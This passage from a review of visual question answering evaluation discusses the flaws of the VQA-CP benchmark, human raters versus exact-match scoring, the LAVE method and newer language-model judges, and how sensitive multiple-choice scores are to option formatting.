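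Pretraining makes classification ALBEF more accurate on both tests but slightly increases its drop. It takes generative ALBEF from the worst model in the table to the best of the Transformers. The pretrained models all still lose 22 to 26 points, while CF-VQA, which has neither a Transformer nor multimodal pretraining, loses only 10. The team concluded that a design aimed at the specific problem helps more than a Transformer or more pretraining data.

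The scores for different question types make this conclusion doubtful. The table below compares CF-VQA with UpDn, the ordinary VQA model this version is based on.

| Type of answer | UpDn on VQA-CP (%) | CF-VQA on VQA-CP (%) | CF-VQA on VQAv2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | 42.3 | 91.2 | 82.5 |
| Number | 11.9 | 13.0 | 44.0 |
| Other | 46.1 | 45.0 | 54.3 |

Almost all of CF-VQA's advantage comes from yes/no questions, and it does better on these when the priors have changed than when they haven't. This would happen if the model favoured answers that were rare in training, but not if it merely ignored the priors.

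### Exploiting the way VQA-CP was made

Teney, Abbasnejad, Kafle and colleagues described this problem in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), a month before CF-VQA appeared. VQA-CP puts each combination of a question's opening words and its answer in either the training set or the test set, so answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. If the answer to a type of question was usually "yes" in training, "no" is a good guess in the test.

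To show how well such guessing can score, they tested a program that doesn't use the image. It picks answers at random, with each answer's probability inversely proportional to its frequency in training for that type of question. The program got 83% of yes/no questions and 49% of number questions right, more than any published method they compared it with, but almost none of the other questions. On questions held out from the training part, where the answer frequencies for each question type are unchanged, its yes/no accuracy was only 55%.

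They also trained an ordinary model with an added penalty for giving the right answer when shown a random image. It scored 55.4% on VQA-CP, more than CF-VQA, but its accuracy on questions other than yes/no and number questions barely changed. Niu and colleagues considered it unfair to compare CF-VQA with methods like this, which alter the training data.

Teney and colleagues found two further faults in how researchers used VQA-CP. It has no official validation set, so nearly everyone chose their settings by looking at the test results. Researchers also checked that a method still worked with unchanged priors by training a second copy on VQAv2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that relies on inverting the training priors has little to invert there, so this check hides how much accuracy the method loses when the priors stay the same.

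The comparison of ViLBERT, ALBEF and CF-VQA apparently has this last fault too, since its VQAv2 scores come from models fine-tuned on VQAv2. The actual drops may be larger. In Teney and colleagues' results, a standard model's score drops 21 points when measured from VQAv2 but 26 when measured from held-out VQA-CP questions.

Later tests confirmed that success on VQA-CP doesn't carry over well to other tests. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, made nine test sets, each targeting a different shortcut, such as answering "green" because the question mentions grass or "tennis" because the image shows a racket. A method that did well on VQA-CP helped on only a few of them. *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports that on GQA-OOD, a robustness test based on GQA, three such methods scored below the model they were supposed to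 improve. Researchers still compete on VQA-CP, as Peng and Wei (2025) do in *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation*.

Agrawal and colleagues cite this criticism as a reason for testing on whole unfamiliar datasets. When researchers know exactly how the test differs from the training data, they can design a method around that difference and overestimate their progress. The team also thought that an unfamiliar dataset is closer to the conditions in which models are actually used, where nobody controls what changes. However, researchers can't tell from a drop between whole datasets what caused it, whereas a drop on VQA-CP points to the answer priors. And if cross-dataset scores became a standard target, researchers could tune their methods to those datasets as well.

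VQA-CP is also hard to use with newer models, because it only works if the model hasn't learned from the test questions. Its test part includes questions from VQAv2's training part. Huang and colleagues' PaliGemma, fine-tuned on VQAv2, scored 86.2% on VQA-CP, almost the same as on VQAv2, but because of this overlap the score isn't evidence that the model can cope with changed priors. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) describes how to avoid this problem by generating images that contradict the expected answer, such as a zebra with an unusual pattern of spots.

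## Human raters and language models as alternatives to exact-match scoring

Exact-match scoring may account for part of the drop in ViLBERT's and ALBEF's scores on unfamiliar datasets. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* gives many examples of good answers that scored zero. One model answered "helmet" to the question "What are they wearing on their heads?" and scored zero because the reference answer in Visual Genome was "helmets". Other models answered "table" instead of "on table", "sunny" instead of "clear", or "pizza slices" instead of "pizza". Sometimes the two answers differ in meaning but could both be right. When asked when a photo was taken, the VQAv2 model answered "winter", while the reference answer was "daytime".

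The team expected exact-match scoring to distort two of their comparisons. They thought it would reject more correct answers from models tested on a dataset they weren't trained on, because those models haven't learned the usual form of that dataset's answers. They expected the same for generative models, which phrase their answers more freely.

### What the raters did and found

To measure the effect, the team hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The raters judged answers from both versions of ViLBERT, fine-tuned on VQAv2, GQA or Visual Genome. The answers were to 10,000 random test questions from each of these datasets and all 1,440 answerable test questions from VizWiz. The team left out models fine-tuned on VizWiz because they reply "unanswerable" so often that human ratings would reveal little.

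Five raters saw each image with the question and the model's answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The team told them to accept only answers that were true of the image and addressed the question directly. For example, "At zoo" was a wrong answer to "Is this at a museum?" even though the picture showed a zoo. The team counted an answer as correct only if at least four of the five accepted it.

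Accuracy was up to 33.5 points higher than with exact match. As expected, it rose more for the generative version on all four test sets, and on most of them it rose more for models trained on other datasets.

The classification version of ViLBERT had usually scored higher than the generative version under exact match, but the generative version did better on every test set when people judged the answers. The comparison is imperfect because the classification model that the raters saw came from ViLBERT's official code, while the generative one came from the team's own code, which uses different image features. However, the official classification model was stronger on GQA than the team's own, scoring 66.8% against 61.5% in-distribution, so the mismatch probably didn't help the generative version there.

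When human raters scored the answers, the drop on unfamiliar datasets became smaller but didn't disappear. The slides for the conference talk on *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* list six remaining gaps for generative ViLBERT, which range from 2.2 to 20.6 points and average about 11. Exact-match scoring therefore accounts for only part of the drop. The six gaps exclude VizWiz because the raters judged no model fine-tuned on it. They didn't judge ALBEF either, so there is no human-rated figure to compare with its average drop of 29.5 points.

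### Problems with the human scores

On 32% of the questions, the raters split three to two, either for or against the answer. Some of these questions are ambiguous. For "Where is he riding?", which has the reference answer "in street", three raters accepted "park" and two rejected it. Others make little sense, such as GQA's "What kind of furniture is playing a game?", whose reference answer is "couch". Because an answer needed four votes, all the split cases counted as wrong. A simple majority rule would have given higher scores in the human evaluation.

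How the team screened raters may also have lowered the scores. They removed raters whose work looked careless, using poor agreement with the automatic score as one sign. They checked samples of the suspicious work by hand, but could still have removed some raters who were right to disagree with exact match.

The raters were stricter than exact match when models fine-tuned on VQAv2 or GQA were tested on VQAv2, and when the GQA model was tested on GQA. Noisy reference answers are one cause. When ten annotators answered "Is the kite flying high enough?", four said "yes" and six said "no". Four matches are enough for full marks, so either answer scores 100%, but four of the five raters rejected "yes". Such contradictions are rare. In each of the three settings, at least four raters rejected between 48 and 128 answers that had an automatic score of 90% or more, which is about 1% of the questions.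 Split votes probably account for more of the difference.

Two of the three settings are in-distribution, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets narrowed partly because scores on the familiar ones fell. The rest of the narrowing came from good answers that exact match had missed.

### A language model as the judge

Human evaluation is too expensive to use routinely. With five raters per answer, rating one model's answers to all the VQAv2 validation questions would take more than a million judgments. The team ended their talk by calling for a better automatic measure or a way to scale up human evaluation.

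Agrawal then worked on an automatic measure with two colleagues at Mila. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) proposed LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), in which a language model decides whether an answer is correct by comparing it with the reference answers.

LAVE first discards any reference answer that is less than a quarter as common as the most common one. It then gives the judge the question, the remaining reference answers and the answer to assess, along with a description of the task and eight worked examples. There is one set of examples for yes/no questions and another for everything else. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a rating *r*, which is 1 for an incorrect answer, 2 for an ambiguous or incomplete one and 3 for a correct one. The score is

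score = (*r* − 1)/2,

so the three ratings become 0, 0.5 and 1. In one of the worked examples, all the annotators wrote that the people in the picture were "sitting", and the model's answer is "they are resting". This gets a 2, and so half marks, because people who are sitting are often resting but not always.

The judge does not receive the image. Mañas and colleagues reasoned that the reference answers already contain most of what the judge needs, because the annotators who wrote them had seen the image. When they assessed 100 answers themselves, they needed the image for 12 and found it helpful for another 11. Adding a caption of the image to the judge's instructions made almost no difference overall.

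### Which good answers exact match misses

To test LAVE, Mañas and colleagues collected human judgments of about 22,100 answers, again from five raters per answer. The questions came from VQAv2, Visual Genome and OK-VQA. The answers came from BLIP-2 and PromptCap, both used without fine-tuning, and from two copies of an older model, BLIP, one fine-tuned on VQAv2 and the other on Visual Genome. This time an answer got half marks if two or three raters accepted it.

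For 16.3% of the answers, at least four raters said "correct" but exact match gave a score of 0.3 or less. The opposite error, accepting an answer that the raters rejected, occurred in only 1.7% of cases. Mañas and colleagues sorted 400 of the missed answers by hand. The table below shows the main types, and some answers belong to more than one.

| Why exact match missed the answer | Example | Share of missed answers |
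| --- | --- | --- |
| The question has several valid answers | Sticks can be for "balance", "pushing" or "skating" | 34% |
| The answer is more or less detailed or wordy than the reference | "pink" and "pink and orange and red" | 28% |
| The answer is a synonym or close to one | "field" and "plains" | 21% |
| The question is too broad or unclear, or the answer very general | "many" as the number of sheep | 18% |
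| The answer has the same stem or different formatting | "rectangular" and "rectangle" | 6% |
| The answer is a broader or narrower term | "vegetables" and "carrots" | 5% |

In another 8% of cases, Mañas and colleagues thought the raters were wrong and exact match was right.

The most common difficulty with exact matching is that people can truthfully say different things about the same picture, and ten annotators won't think of all of them. Better clean-up of the text, to handle mistakes like "helmet" for "helmets", would fix only about 6% of the missed answers, and a good dictionary of synonyms perhaps another fifth.

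The same is true of a related task, naming the activity in a photograph. Yao, Jarvis and Jiang (2025), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition*, grouped verbs that could describe the same image. When they accepted synonyms, such as "teaching" for "lecturing", the models' accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points. Accepting verbs for a different aspect of the scene, such as "performing" for a marching band, added another 9 to 27 points.

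### Where the judge helps and where it doesn't

Mañas and colleagues then compared each scoring method with the human scores, using Spearman's rank correlation multiplied by 100. Overall, exact match reached 60.1, and LAVE reached 68.9 with GPT-3.5 as the judge. With two freely available models, Flan-T5 and Vicuna, LAVE reached 65.0 and 64.1, hardly better than the 63.9 of a much simpler method that gives partial credit for similar spelling. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, reached only 31.5, possibly because its designers meant it for whole sentences.

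The overall figures hide large differences between settings.

| Model that answered | Test questions | Exact match | LAVE with GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP-2 | VQAv2 | 71.5 | 74.3 |
| BLIP-2 | Visual Genome | 41.2 | 60.2 |
| BLIP-2 | OK-VQA | 48.7 | 61.5 |
| PromptCap | VQAv2 | 65.8 | 72.0 |
| PromptCap | OK-VQA | 48.2 | 57.4 |
| BLIP fine-tuned on VQAv2 | Visual Genome | 41.9 | 58.5 |
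| BLIP fine-tuned on VQAv2 | OK-VQA | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| BLIP fine-tuned on Visual Genome | VQAv2 | 84.9 | 83.6 |
| BLIP fine-tuned on Visual Genome | OK-VQA | 70.4 | 70.0 |

LAVE gains most on Visual Genome, where exact match has only one reference answer to compare with. But only the last four rows involve fine-tuning on one dataset and testing on another, as Agrawal and colleagues did, and exact match is slightly ahead in three of them.

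Mañas and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the answers. Human raters gave BLIP's answers an average score of 0.53, compared with 0.76 for BLIP-2 and PromptCap. Exact match is good at rejecting wrong answers, whereas the judge accepts some of them. GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" as the answer to "What does this device generally do?"

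Exact match also did better than the judge on yes/no questions, with a correlation of 91.4 against 88.4. For 38% of these questions, the reference answers included both "yes" and "no", which made the judge's ratings less reliable. The judge could also rate answers too highly when they were neither "yes" nor "no". If a model answers "tile" when asked whether the floor is made of wood, a judge may rate this as plausible, while human raters tend to mark it wrong.

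This leniency could make the drop in accuracy from familiar to unfamiliar datasets look too small, because models make more mistakes on unfamiliar data and so give a lenient judge more wrong answers to accept. Exact match errs the other way, making the drop look too large. Mañas and colleagues didn't use LAVE to repeat the full four-dataset comparison, so it is unclear how much its leniency would affect the drop.

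The choice of method may matter less for ranking models. On OK-VQA, LAVE and exact match ranked the four models in the same order, though LAVE gave BLIP-2 and PromptCap closer scores. Mañas and colleagues recommended using exact match while developing a model, because it is fast, and LAVE for the final comparison.

### Newer judges

GPT-3.5 is very weak by the standards of late 2026, and newer judges agree with people much more closely. In *VISTAQA*, Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test in which models must answer a question and mark the part of the image that supports the answer. They compared three methods of scoring the answers with human verdicts on 250 responses, roughly half of them correct. GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 93.2% of the responses, while exact match agreed with them on 52.0%.

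They also calculated Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

After correction for chance agreement of about 0.5, exact match scores 0 and GPT-5.4 scores (0.932 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.864. Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scores 0.840, so a good judge needn't be expensive.

Exact match also had an F1 score of 0, so it accepted none of the answers that people considered correct. Together with a κ of 0, this implies that it rejected all 250 responses and agreed with people on 52% only because people judged that many wrong. Presumably the models wrote phrases or sentences that never equalled the reference answer. Exact match is useless for such answers, but it can still work reasonably well for models that have learned to reply in one or two words.

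Language models can still be too lenient as judges. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions with images from Korean online forums and had GPT-5-Mini grade the answers against a checklist. On a sample of 250 answers, scores from four different judges correlated closely (0.86 to 0.90 between pairs). Human ratings also agreed well with GPT-5-Mini's verdicts (a correlation of 0.82). Where agreement was low, the judge had usually looked for keywords superficially or been too lenient.

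These correlations can't rule out a shared bias, because the judges' scores would still correlate if every judge were equally generous. The people in this check also rated how appropriate GPT-5-Mini's verdicts were instead of grading the answers independently, and seeing a verdict first may have made them more likely to agree with it.

A common precaution is to use several judges. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, scored answers by a majority vote of GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B. A majority vote removes mistakes that only one judge makes, but not those that two or three share. All three judges were also among the models tested, so each helped score its own answers. The reference answers should limit any resulting bias, but they can't rule it out where the wording is open to interpretation.

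### Multiple choice

Researchers can avoid judging free-form answers by giving a model a few options and asking for the letter of the right one. A program can then score the reply without interpreting it. However, this format makes the task easier and less realistic, since a blind person asking what is in a can has no list of options to provide.

Multiple-choice scores also depend on how the options are formatted. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on five datasets. They combined four kinds of label (such as "A" or "1"), four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options, which gave 48 formats with the same meaning. They also rotated the order of the options, because models were already known to favour certain positions. In the worst case, changing the format moved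 the model LLaVA-OV from second-to-last place to first, with a difference in accuracy of nearly 50 points.

Much of this comes from tokenization, which splits text into chunks before the model processes it. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so "A" never appears as a separate token in the prompt, although the model has to answer with it. Accuracy fell sharply in such formats for LLaVA-OV and several other models, while Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL did well. Newer models are less erratic but still sensitive to the format. GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy on one dataset ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%, though it beat the smaller GPT-5.2-nano in all 48 formats.

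Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the options and had the models answer freely. They compared the models' rankings with and without options using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and only 0.09 on a third, where the rankings agreed on little more than half of the pairs. A language model scored the free answers, and Rosenthal and colleagues hadn't systematically checked its scores against people's, so some of the disagreement could come from errors in its scoring.
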